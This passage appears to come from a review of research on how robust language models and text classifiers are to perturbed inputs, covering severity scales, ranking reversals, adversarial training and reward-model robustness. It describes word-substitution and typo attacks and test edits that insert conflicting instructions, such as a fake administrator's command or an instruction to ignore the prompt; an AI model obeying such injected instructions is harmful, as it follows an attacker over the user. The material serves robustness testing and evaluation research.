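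The differences are small, and for three of the seven edits each score comes from only 200 hand-checked texts, so some of the crossings may be due to chance. But a ranking at a single severity can't show whether the curves cross. Someone choosing a model would do better to estimate how noisy their own inputs are and compare models at that level.

### A test with five levels

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven families of edits at five levels to 100 school mathematics problems. A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, and automatic checks accepted 4,473. Four models answered every accepted problem: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini.

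Six of the families leave the correct answer unchanged:

- paraphrase
- noisy input, such as misspellings
- formatting
- irrelevant but plausible sentences
- context load, which pads the problem with inessential material on the same topic
- conflicting instructions, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command

The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so a model should refuse or point out what is wrong.

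Asking a language model for a level-3 edit doesn't guarantee that it will produce one. Golsefid therefore measured the altered text and assigned the level afterwards. For five families, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

change = 1 − 2M ÷ T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. The level of a conflicting instruction depends on how explicit the conflict is, and the unanswerable problems have five types instead of five strengths.

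A model's collapse point in a family is the lowest level k at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems:

collapse point = min{k : accuracy at level k < 0.80 × clean accuracy}

The collapse threshold is 80% of a model's accuracy on the unaltered problems. It is 71.4% for GPT-4o mini, which answered 89.3% of them correctly, and 57.8% for Phi-4-mini, which answered 72.3%. Scaling the threshold this way makes models of different ability easier to compare, but the 80% cutoff is a choice, and a model that stays just above it is never counted as collapsing.

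Golsefid also reports stability, a version of accuracy in which heavily changed texts count more:

stability = Σ(correctness × change) ÷ Σ(change)

If a model solves a problem with a change of 0.1 and fails one with a change of 0.4, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.2. The first row of the table shows clean accuracy, and the other rows show stability, with the collapse point in brackets where there is one.

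| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Noisy input | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Context load | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
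| Unanswerable | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The order of GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini depends on the perturbation family. GPT-4o mini scores much higher on noisy input (0.853 against 0.472), but Phi-4-mini scores higher on context load (0.776 against 0.648). If a suite contained only these two families and weighted them equally, GPT-4o mini would lead by 0.75 to 0.62. Phi-4-mini would lead only if context load had more than about three quarters of the weight.

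The order changes again if we divide each stability score by the model's clean accuracy. GPT-4o mini keeps 96% of its clean accuracy on noisy input and 73% under context load, an average of 84%. Phi-4-mini keeps 65% and 107%, an average of 86%. With equal weights, GPT-4o mini has the higher average stability score, but Phi-4-mini keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy.

The gap on noisy input is far too wide to be due to chance, but the gap on context load is less certain because all 737 tests in that family come from the same 100 problems. In all six families that preserve the answer, o4-mini ranks first and Gemini second, and only the order of the two weaker models changes.

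The unanswerable problems give a very different ranking, with Phi-4-mini first. The collapse points on these problems mean little, because Golsefid numbered the five types without ordering them by difficulty. Level 5 is an impossible premise, which Phi-4-mini recognised 47% of the time and the other three models only 7% to 8% of the time. If that type had been level 1, all four models would have collapsed at level 1.

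These problems also affect the overall severity curve. When scores are averaged over all seven families, the four models keep the same order as on clean text through level 4. At level 5, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini tie at 0.41, largely because that level contains the impossible premises.

### Why equal severity is hard to define

Typos and irrelevant text have no natural common scale, so level 3 of one can't be compared directly with level 3 of the other. On Golsefid's measure of change, adding irrelevant text as long as the original problem gives a change of 0.33, because two thirds of the characters in the two versions combined still match. Typos would have to replace about a third of all the letters to reach the same value, which would make many problems unreadable. (These examples are our own.) Golsefid therefore uses separate boundaries for each perturbation family, so level 3 means "moderate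 for this family" and doesn't imply that two families are equally hard.

Researchers can measure a perturbation's severity by counting changed characters, by comparing embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each text's meaning), or by asking people or a language model whether the meaning has changed. These methods can disagree. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters only a few letters but changes the meaning, while a thorough paraphrase alters most of the letters and may change nothing important.

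Tran compared all three measures on 313 pairs of original and altered texts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity and −0.37 with edit distance, the number of character changes relative to the length of the text. Two perturbation families that match on one measure could therefore differ widely on another. The exact correlations are uncertain because all the pairs came from only six source texts.

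Chen and colleagues make a related objection to suites that discard any edit below a fixed similarity threshold. Such a filter can reject a sentence with ordinary typos as unnatural, even though readers would easily understand it. When people rated altered texts, the amount of change predicted their ratings better than grammar errors, sentence similarity or perplexity (how unlikely a language model finds a text) did. But the kind of edit also mattered a lot, so the same amount of change preserved meaning better for some kinds than for others.

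A smaller edit isn't necessarily easier for a model either. Xu and colleagues grouped 67 edits to an agent's tools by size, using Hunyuan-3-High.

| Edit | Number of edits | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Change the values a tool accepts | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Add a fake tool | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |

The smallest edit, rewriting a tool's description, did the most damage. One rewritten description falsely said that the tool could read only certain file types. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description is harder to notice than a missing tool because the tool still runs and gives no error message.

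That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to a net loss of four successes for rewritten descriptions and one for each of the other edits. The groups also contain different tasks, and Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. The comparison does show that an edit's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty, so it may be wrong to label a suite's smallest edits "mild".

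### Average and worst-case scores

One model can have the higher average accuracy while another has the higher per-item worst-case score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Suppose model X answers nine of the ten versions of every question correctly. Its average is 90%, but its worst-case score is zero. Model Y answers every version of 70% of the questions correctly and no version of the rest, so it scores 70% on both.

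RobTest reports both scores at several degrees of severity, with at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree. It can place edits without information about the model or aim them at the words that most affect its predictions. The table shows RoBERTa-base's accuracy on film reviews with typos. Its accuracy on the unaltered reviews was 95.3%.

| Severity | Untargeted, average | Untargeted, worst | Targeted, average | Targeted, worst |
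|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |

At a severity of 0.05, targeted typos do more harm on average, but untargeted typos give the lower worst-case score. Chen and colleagues suggest that targeted edits affect only a few important words, so they produce less variety. Even a model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each of 100 versions would get all 100 right only 37% of the time.

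Worst-case scores also make models hard to tell apart at high severity, because most scores fall close to zero. Averages are more useful there, and they are also closer to what happens when ordinary users make mistakes. The worst case matters more if an attacker can keep trying until something works.

To get a single score, RobTest combines the results from the most severe edits to the mildest:

new score = β × previous score + (1 − β) × result at the next milder severity

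When β is 0.5, the mildest typos account for half of the final score, the next mildest for a quarter and the next for an eighth. Under the paper's formula, a larger β gives more weight to severe edits, although the paper's text states the opposite. If two models' severity curves cross, the choice of β can decide which model ranks higher. Chen and colleagues compared only RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, and the larger model was more robust in every category, so their results contain no such reversal.

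### When an edit changes the correct answer

An edit that changes the correct answer can reverse a ranking if the answer key stays the same. Let v be the share of questions whose answers have changed. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − v) × accuracy on valid questions + v × share of changed questions on which the model keeps the old answer

Suppose model X answers 90% of the valid questions correctly and gives the old answer on 10% of the questions whose answers have changed. For model Y, the figures are 85% and 50%. If 20% of the answers have changed but the suite still counts the old ones as correct, Y scores 78% and X scores 74%. X is more accurate on the valid questions and misses fewer changes, yet it ranks below Y whenever more than about 11% of the answers have changed.

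An edit can also leave a question with no sensible answer. Both models are then more or less guessing, so the gap between their scores narrows and chance can more easily reverse their order.

Invalid edits were common in older tests. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge altered texts. For typos, repeated words and changes to verbs, 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negation and changed word order, only 39% made sense and matched the original label, while 12% made sense but needed a different label and 49% no longer made sense.

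Moradi and Samwald corrected or removed invalid texts by hand for three of those four edits, but not for changes in word order. In one example, "What is the most common eye color?" became "What is the common most color eye?" XLNet was more robust to this edit than the other models. With one edit per text, XLNet had a higher average score than RoBERTa over the seven word-level edits on four of the five tasks. Without the word-order edit, RoBERTa has the higher average on all four. The order of the two models on these tasks therefore depends on an edit of doubtful validity, though the gaps are under a point.

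Methods that search for edits that a model gets wrong seem especially prone to this problem. Human annotators hired by Chen and colleagues judged only 20% to 31.5% of the texts from three such methods valid. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most methods fooled their target models but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) measured how much the results would change under stricter checks. People rated whether altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Morris and colleagues then raised the required similarity until the average rating was about 4 and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors.

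| Dataset | Success rate, original checks | Success rate, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate is the share of texts for which the method found an edit that made BERT misclassify the text. It fell by 71 to 88 points, so BERT could look very fragile or fairly robust depending on the checks. The similarity requirements caused most of the fall. Removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset.

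Some of the lost edits may have been valid, since strict automatic checks can also reject harmless changes. Morris and colleagues ran this comparison only on BERT, so it doesn't show whether stricter checks would reorder several models. They did find that using the same checks reversed the order of two attack methods. Earlier publications had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler used looser checks. When both search methods used the same checks on the MR dataset, GeneticAttack's had the higher success rate, at 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose checks and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones.

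## Whether gains against one kind of perturbation carry over to others

Training a model to resist one kind of perturbation often helps it resist others, but the benefit varies, and sometimes the model becomes more vulnerable to them. Training on paraphrases has helped against word substitutions and, on average, against a wide mix of other edits. Training on small changes to a model's internal word representations has helped against some word-substitution attacks, but in one study it made others more successful. Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers, so it is a weaker guide to recent general-purpose models.

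### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how far gains carry over. Each row is a perturbation family used in training, each column is a family used in testing, and each cell is a gain:

gain(i, j) = perturbed accuracy on family j after training on family i − perturbed accuracy on family j without that training

The diagonal cells show gains against the family used in training. If robustness were a single property, training on any family would raise accuracy in every column, though perhaps by different amounts. If resisting typos and resisting paraphrases were separate skills, only the diagonal cells would be positive. A negative cell means training against one family made the model worse on another.

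The matrix also needs a column for clean accuracy. If typo training raises a model's accuracy on paraphrased questions from 75% to 79%, but accuracy on the original questions also rises by 4 points, the gain may reflect general improvement at the task rather than transfer. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports a similar result, in which models trained on heavily perturbed instructions tended to do better on both noisy and standard prompts.

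Some early work on this question concerned machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2018 that both artificial and natural noise break translation models. In 2019, Karpukhin and colleagues reported that training on artificial noise helped models handle natural misspellings, so gains carried over between two closely related kinds of perturbation.

### Seven kinds of training against four attacks

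Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They compared ordinary training with seven alternatives:

- **Back-translation** adds copies of the training texts that software has translated into another language and back, which produces paraphrases.
- **SSMBA** adds copies in which a language model has replaced some of the words.
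- **A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack** are attacks that replace words. Here they generate altered texts while the model is training.
- **PGD-AT and LDS** change the numbers that represent each word inside the model and leave the text alone. PGD-AT trains the model to give the correct answer after the change, and LDS trains it to give the same output as before.

They then ran four word-substitution attacks on each version. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training took off an attack's success rate on IMDB, compared with ordinary BERT. A minus sign means that the attack succeeded more often. (We calculated the changes from the published rates.)

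| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 34.7 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 3.6 |
| SSMBA | −0.7 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| A2T | −5.9 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| A2T-MLM | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 11.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| PGD-AT | −14.1 | 16.5 | 7.8 | −19.8 |
| LDS | −10.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | −24.4 |

Back-translation helped against all four attacks on both IMDB and MR, although none of the attacks paraphrases whole sentences. On MR, where reviews are short, the gains were 3.4 to 9.3 points. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary BERT's on both datasets, so general improvement at the task doesn't explain the gains. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that back-translation worked so well on IMDB because long reviews are easier to paraphrase well and in varied ways.

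A2T is the only method used in both training and testing. A2T training gained 8.4 points against A2T itself, less than the 11.1 points it gained against PSO, which finds replacement words in a different way. This makes it unlikely that resisting each attack is an entirely separate skill. But A2T training made TextFooler more successful on IMDB, even though both attacks use word vectors to choose replacements that are close in meaning. On MR, the same training lowered TextFooler's success rate by 4.2 points, so the loss on IMDB may not be a stable effect.

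PGD-AT and LDS have the most uneven results. On MR, A2T's success rate against PGD-AT was 20.9%, the lowest for any of the eight models, while TextFooler's was 87.8%, the second-highest. A suite with only A2T would therefore rank PGD-AT first, and one with only TextFooler would rank it seventh.

The way the attacks select words may contribute to this. A2T picks the words with the largest gradients, which measure how much the model's error changes with small changes in a word's representation. PGD-AT and LDS train the model against changes that are also computed from gradients. TextFooler instead picks words by removing them and measuring how much the prediction changes. This explanation is ours, and the experiment doesn't test it.

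### Whether defences keep their order

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defenses for BERT against three attacks, under the same limits on how much text an attack could change. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts each from IMDB and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic.

All eleven defences raised accuracy under every attack on both datasets, giving 66 gains in total. To test whether the best defence against one attack is also the best against another, we calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings of the defences.

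| Attacks compared | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler and TextBugger | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| TextFooler and BERT-Attack | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| TextBugger and BERT-Attack | 0.00 | 0.84 |

On IMDB, the defences ranked in mostly the same order under each attack. On AG News, they ranked similarly under TextFooler and TextBugger but very differently under BERT-Attack. In this study, TextFooler and TextBugger both took replacement words from fixed sets of word vectors, while BERT-Attack used BERT to suggest words that fit the context. A defence that works against one source of replacements may therefore work less well against another.

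Sampling error could account for some of the reordering, because many of the BERT-Attack scores are within a few points of each other and each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. It can't easily explain the reversal between the two strongest defences. Under TextFooler, FreeLB++, which trains on large changes to word representations, scored 51.5%, while RanMASK, which hides random words and averages the model's predictions, scored 37.9%. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK scored 49.5% and FreeLB++ scored 41.8%.

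Improving a defence can also help against some attacks and not others. Li and colleagues built FreeLB++ from FreeLB by removing the limit on the size of the changes and searching for longer. On AG News, this raised accuracy by 19.9 points under TextFooler and 23.0 under TextBugger, but lowered it by 2.1 under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, it raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points under all three.

In the two studies, training on changed word representations had opposite effects on robustness to TextFooler. Li and colleagues found that PGD-K, a close relative of PGD-AT, raised accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 10.3% to 26.0%. Altinisik and colleagues found that PGD-AT raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7%.

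The size of the changes used in training may explain part of the conflict. On AG News, Li and colleagues measured 21.8% accuracy under TextFooler after training with changes limited to 0.01, and 45.2% with a limit of 1. Altinisik and colleagues used a limit of 0.003. But the two papers may measure size differently, and a small limit would better explain why training brought no gain than why it brought a loss.

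A more recent comparison found a more consistent ranking of defences. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) compared their own defence, growth bound matrices, with four earlier ones. They tested two older neural networks, a convolutional network and an LSTM, on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic. They ran three attacks, which drew synonyms from different sources, including the dictionary WordNet.

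For each combination of network and dataset, the five defences ranked in the same order under all three attacks, apart from one tie. Growth bound matrices always ranked first. With the convolutional network on IMDB, they raised accuracy under attack from 0.6–2.6% to 76.3–84.3%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

The order of the defences was less stable across networks. A defence called interval bound propagation came second on IMDB with the convolutional network and fourth with the LSTM. All three attacks replace words with near-synonyms, so the results cover only a narrow part of the transfer matrix. Bouri and Saoud leave attacks that delete words to future work.

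### From paraphrases to other transformations

The widest test of transfer here uses reward models, which score other models' answers and help to train those models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to pairs of answers from an existing benchmark, RewardBench, including typos, quotation marks, deleted words, misleading comments in program code and an instruction to ignore part of the prompt. A reward model is correct on a pair if it gives the better answer the higher score.

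Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model using only paraphrases. For each training answer y with a known score s, Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase y′, and the training minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here x is the prompt, r is the model's score, and α, which they set to 10, controls the weight of the second term. The first term rewards accurate scores, and the second penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares this model with one that had ordinary training. Perturbed accuracy combines all the transformations, including paraphrase.

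| Subset | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 points |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on paraphrases generalises well to other transformations. In support of this, the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs shrank in every subset, even when paraphrase was left out of the average. But part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the originals. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better results on altered pairs and 3.1 from worse results on the originals. In Safety, accuracy fell on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals.

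The training therefore transferred in three of the four subsets, as measured by perturbed accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety was the exception because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. But the data had no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs, which cover both, still rose by 3.2 points.

On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrases barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the average drop under the other transformations nearly halved (17.1 to 8.9). Subtracting these drops from clean accuracy, we estimate that accuracy fell from about 64% to 60% on paraphrased pairs and rose from about 53.5% to 57.5% under the other transformations. This assumes that each average covers roughly the same pairs. Oddly, the model gained on the other transformations but not on paraphrases, which it had trained against. One difference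 between training and testing is that training paraphrased only the answers, while the benchmark also paraphrases the prompts.

An average over so many transformations can hide losses on some of them, but Wu and colleagues report separately on one edit that has little in common with a paraphrase. This edit puts the better answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. The drop under this edit still shrank as they increased α.

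The loss of clean accuracy didn't make the reward model less useful in practice. When Wu and colleagues used it to choose or train on another model's answers, a language model acting as judge picked the results over those from the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

### Training a model to repair instructions

A developer can have a model undo perturbations instead of making it robust to them. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) altered the instructions for three classification tasks but not the texts to be classified. They used two attacks, TextFooler to replace words and DeepWordBug to add typos, and searched for the edits that most reduced the performance of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large.

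Agrawal and colleagues' simplest defence gives the model a few examples of repaired text and has it rewrite the instruction before using it. An iterative version repeats the rewriting up to five times. They also fine-tuned the models to repair text, using 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts. A fourth approach, alignment, trains a model to give altered and original instructions similar internal representations. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy, where lower is better.

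| Defence | Word substitutions | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Iterative repair without fine-tuning | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Iterative repair with fine-tuning | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| Alignment of representations | 11.3% | 5.3% |

All three methods did better than no defence against both kinds of edit. Compared with untrained repair, fine-tuning helped with word substitutions but doubled the loss from typos. A developer who tested only one kind of edit would therefore miss either the clear improvement or the harm.

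The training pairs came from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, and the test instructions also came from PromptBench, so the training data may have contained edits much like those in the test. The experiment therefore isn't a clean test of transfer to unseen perturbations. Still, the results show that training on a mixture of perturbations can improve the average while weakening a skill the model already had.

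### Why some gains carry over

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the attacks overlap. If two attacks replace "film" with "movie", a model that has learned to treat the words alike will resist both. This would explain why the defences in Li and colleagues' study ranked similarly under TextFooler and TextBugger. Overlap explains less of the result from reWordBench, where training on paraphrases helped with edits that have no obvious connection to rewording.

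Different edits may also disrupt tokenisation, the step that splits text into the words and word fragments a model reads, in similar ways. A swapped letter and a missing letter can both break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. Training on one might then help with the other but do little for paraphrases made of ordinary words. None of the experiments above isolates this effect. A direct test would compare edits that break words into fragments with edits of the same size that don't.

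Some training methods aim for invariance, meaning that a small change in a model's input should change its output only a little. The penalty in reWordBench is an example. Wu and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, using the same paraphrases as ordinary extra examples. Its perturbed accuracy was 0.5 to 3.1 points lower than the penalised model's in all four subsets. Since both models were trained on the same paraphrases, the difference must come from how the training used them.

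The growth bound matrices of Bouri and Saoud pursue invariance without using any altered texts. Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how fast output i of a network can change as input number j changes. If a perturbation changes the inputs by amounts δ_j, then

change in output i ≤ Σ_j M_ij × |δ_j|

Training adds the sum of all the entries to the model's usual loss, so the network learns to classify correctly while keeping these limits low. The formula doesn't refer to a particular list of synonyms, which may help explain why the gains held across three attacks. But it compares inputs of the same length. Deleting a word shifts every later word to a new position, which can be a large change in the inputs even if the meaning is the same.

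### Perturbations that a model notices easily

Another explanation concerns how readily a model detects a perturbation. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, call this learnability. To measure it, they gave each text a random label, 0 or 1, and perturbed some of the texts labelled 1. The labels had nothing to do with the content, so the perturbation was the only useful clue. After training, they compared the model's accuracy on test texts labelled 1 with and without the perturbation:

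learnability = accuracy on perturbed texts − accuracy on the same texts unperturbed

A model that has learned the clue perfectly outputs 1 for every perturbed text and 0 for every unperturbed one, so its learnability is 1. Zhang, Pan and colleagues varied the share of texts with the clue from 0.1% to 100% and combined the results, which shows how little evidence a model needs to learn it.

They tested eight perturbations on four models, including BERT and XLNet, and three datasets. In a separate experiment with the real labels, they measured how much each perturbation reduced accuracy, and how much accuracy the model regained after training on examples with the same perturbation. The table gives their Spearman correlations across model-perturbation pairs.

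| Dataset | Learnability and robustness | Learnability and gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.64 | 0.76 |
| Yelp | −0.82 | 0.85 |
| Quora question pairs | −0.70 | 0.75 |

Perturbations that a model learned to detect easily tended to hurt it more, and training against them tended to help more. On IMDB, the easiest perturbation to detect on average was replacing letters with digits, as in "d3m3an0r", followed by replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. Zhang, Pan and colleagues think these edits are easy to detect because they strongly disrupt tokenisation.

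The second correlation may partly follow from the first, because a perturbation that reduces accuracy more also leaves more to regain. Zhang, Pan and colleagues argue that learnability could also explain the second correlation by causing both the loss and the gain, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown the relationship between learnability and robustness to be causal.

They trained only on the perturbation they then tested, so their results don't show whether gains carry over to other perturbations. The results do suggest a way to think about the question. Learning to detect and decode digits in place of letters is of little use against paraphrases, but learning to represent altered and original texts alike may help more generally. Zhang, Pan and colleagues propose training models to represent the two alike, which would make perturbations harder to detect. The alignment method of Agrawal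 and colleagues is similar. It helped against both word substitutions and typos, but against typos it was the weakest of the three defences in the table.

### When robustness to one kind rules out robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, for some pairs of perturbation types, no training could make a model robust to both. The proof concerns a constructed data distribution, and their experiments used images.

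Suppose a classifier judges film reviews from one strong clue and many weak ones, which normally agree. Perturbation A can reverse the strong clue, and perturbation B can reverse all the weak ones. An input with a negative strong clue and positive weak clues could then be a positive review altered by A or a negative review altered by B. Whichever answer the classifier gives for that input will be wrong in one of the two cases. If both perturbations always succeed and are equally common, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy on balanced data.

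The conflict arises because the altered input no longer shows which review it came from. A perturbation that preserves the correct answer for a human reader must leave enough information to recover it, so resisting typos need not conflict in this way with resisting paraphrases. The losses from PGD-AT and LDS under TextFooler are therefore not evidence that a trade-off is unavoidable. In the same experiment, back-translation improved results under all four attacks.

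### Training on a suite's own transformations

A developer who knows which transformations a suite uses can train on them directly. Li and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. Three of their defences, SAFER, DNE and ASCC, rely on a list of synonyms. These defences used different lists from the attacker's in the main comparison, and the attacker's own list in an extra test on AG News. The table shows accuracy under attack.

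| Defence | TextFooler, separate list | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextBugger, separate list | TextBugger, attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | – | 23.5% | – |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

Using the attacker's list raised accuracy under attack by a further 7 to 16 points, averaging about 13, and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. With a separate list, a defence kept between 25% and 65% of the gain it had with the attacker's list (our calculation). DNE lost the most, with its gain under TextBugger falling from 18.7 points with the attacker's list to 4.7 without it.

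An advantage of this size can change a ranking. DNE ranked ninth of the eleven defences under TextFooler in the main comparison, but it would have ranked second if it had been the only defence to use the attacker's list.

These figures may understate the advantage, because the separate lists were fairly similar. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. A defence facing an unfamiliar kind of edit could keep less of its gain. The test covers only synonym substitution on one dataset with BERT, so a modern suite with dozens of transformations could give a larger or smaller figure.

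Li and colleagues recommend assuming that a defence has no access to the attacker's synonyms. The same rule would be useful for a suite whose code is public, since a high score could otherwise come from training on its particular edits. A developer can check for this by leaving one perturbation family out of training and reporting the gain on that family separately.

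## Whether robustness is one property of a model

Training a model on paraphrases can help it with quite different edits, yet a model that handles typos well may still fail on text with stray quotation marks. Researchers explain these mixed results in three ways. Robustness could be a general trait, so that some models tolerate harmless changes of every kind better than others do, and each suite measures it with different edits. It could be a by-product of mastering a task, so that a model that really knows how to answer a question can answer it however someone writes it. Or it could be a set of separate tolerances, so that a model's resistance to typos is largely unrelated to its resistance to padding.

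### Splitting a score into parts

On a given task, a model's score under one perturbation family has five parts:

score = family average + competence + general robustness + family-specific robustness + noise

The family average is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The other parts are the model's differences from the average model. Of these, only competence and noise affect the score on clean questions, so subtracting the perturbed score from the clean one removes competence and leaves the two kinds of robustness, plus the noise from both scores.

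In *Position*, Jo and Wilson use a similar equation, in which an observed score is the sum of a true score, a systematic shift from the wording, and random error. They argue that evaluators can't treat the shift as random error. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same people or process produced all of them, so the shifts may not cancel out.

The three explanations differ in the size of each part. The table shows how this affects the correlation between two perturbation families that share one clean run, using an invented set of models. Competence has a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points), the noise in each score has a variance of 1, and, except in the last row, the two kinds of robustness have a combined variance of 8.

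| How models differ in robustness | Correlation by perturbed accuracy | Correlation by drop |
|---|---|---|
| Only in general robustness | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Half general, half family-specific | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Only in family-specific robustness | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Not at all, apart from competence | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Perturbed accuracy barely distinguishes the four cases, because it depends mostly on competence in all of them, but accuracy drops distinguish them much better. The last row is the simplest form of the by-product view, and its correlation of 0.50 comes entirely from error in the shared clean score. The correlation would be higher if less competent models also lost more accuracy.

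In Brittlebench, the average correlation between families is 0.90 by perturbed accuracy and 0.02 by drop. These results look most like the third row, but eight models are too few to be sure.

### The case that robustness comes with competence

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues make the strongest case for the by-product view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB film reviews to GPQA's very hard science questions. Each model answered every question 24 times, once for each combination of two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures (which control how random a model's answers are). They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

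Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this strict measure of consistency. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with 1.05 more points of consistency. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues explain this by how models learn. Different models tend to master tasks in a similar order, and once a question is easy for a model, it stays easy in another form. They expect models to become robust as they approach top scores on each task, and suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately.

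They also point to ToRR, the benchmark of questions about tables, which has different tasks and a different measure of robustness. ToRR defines robustness as 1 minus the gap between a model's best and worst scores on a question, averaged over all questions. On one of its datasets, WikiTableQuestions, we calculate a rank correlation of 0.93 between the performance and robustness of 14 models. This is better evidence than the pooled regression, because all the models faced the same questions.

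FinQA, a dataset of financial questions, fits less well. The correlation there is 0.38, mainly because Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest performance of the 14 models (0.04) and the highest robustness (0.63). A model that nearly always fails has almost no gap between its best and worst scores. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.74.

The same results are evidence against robustness being a strong general trait. Between the two datasets of table questions, the models' performance rankings correlate at 0.75, but their robustness rankings correlate at only 0.15, or 0.23 without Llama 3.1 8B.

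### What the 92.4% leaves out

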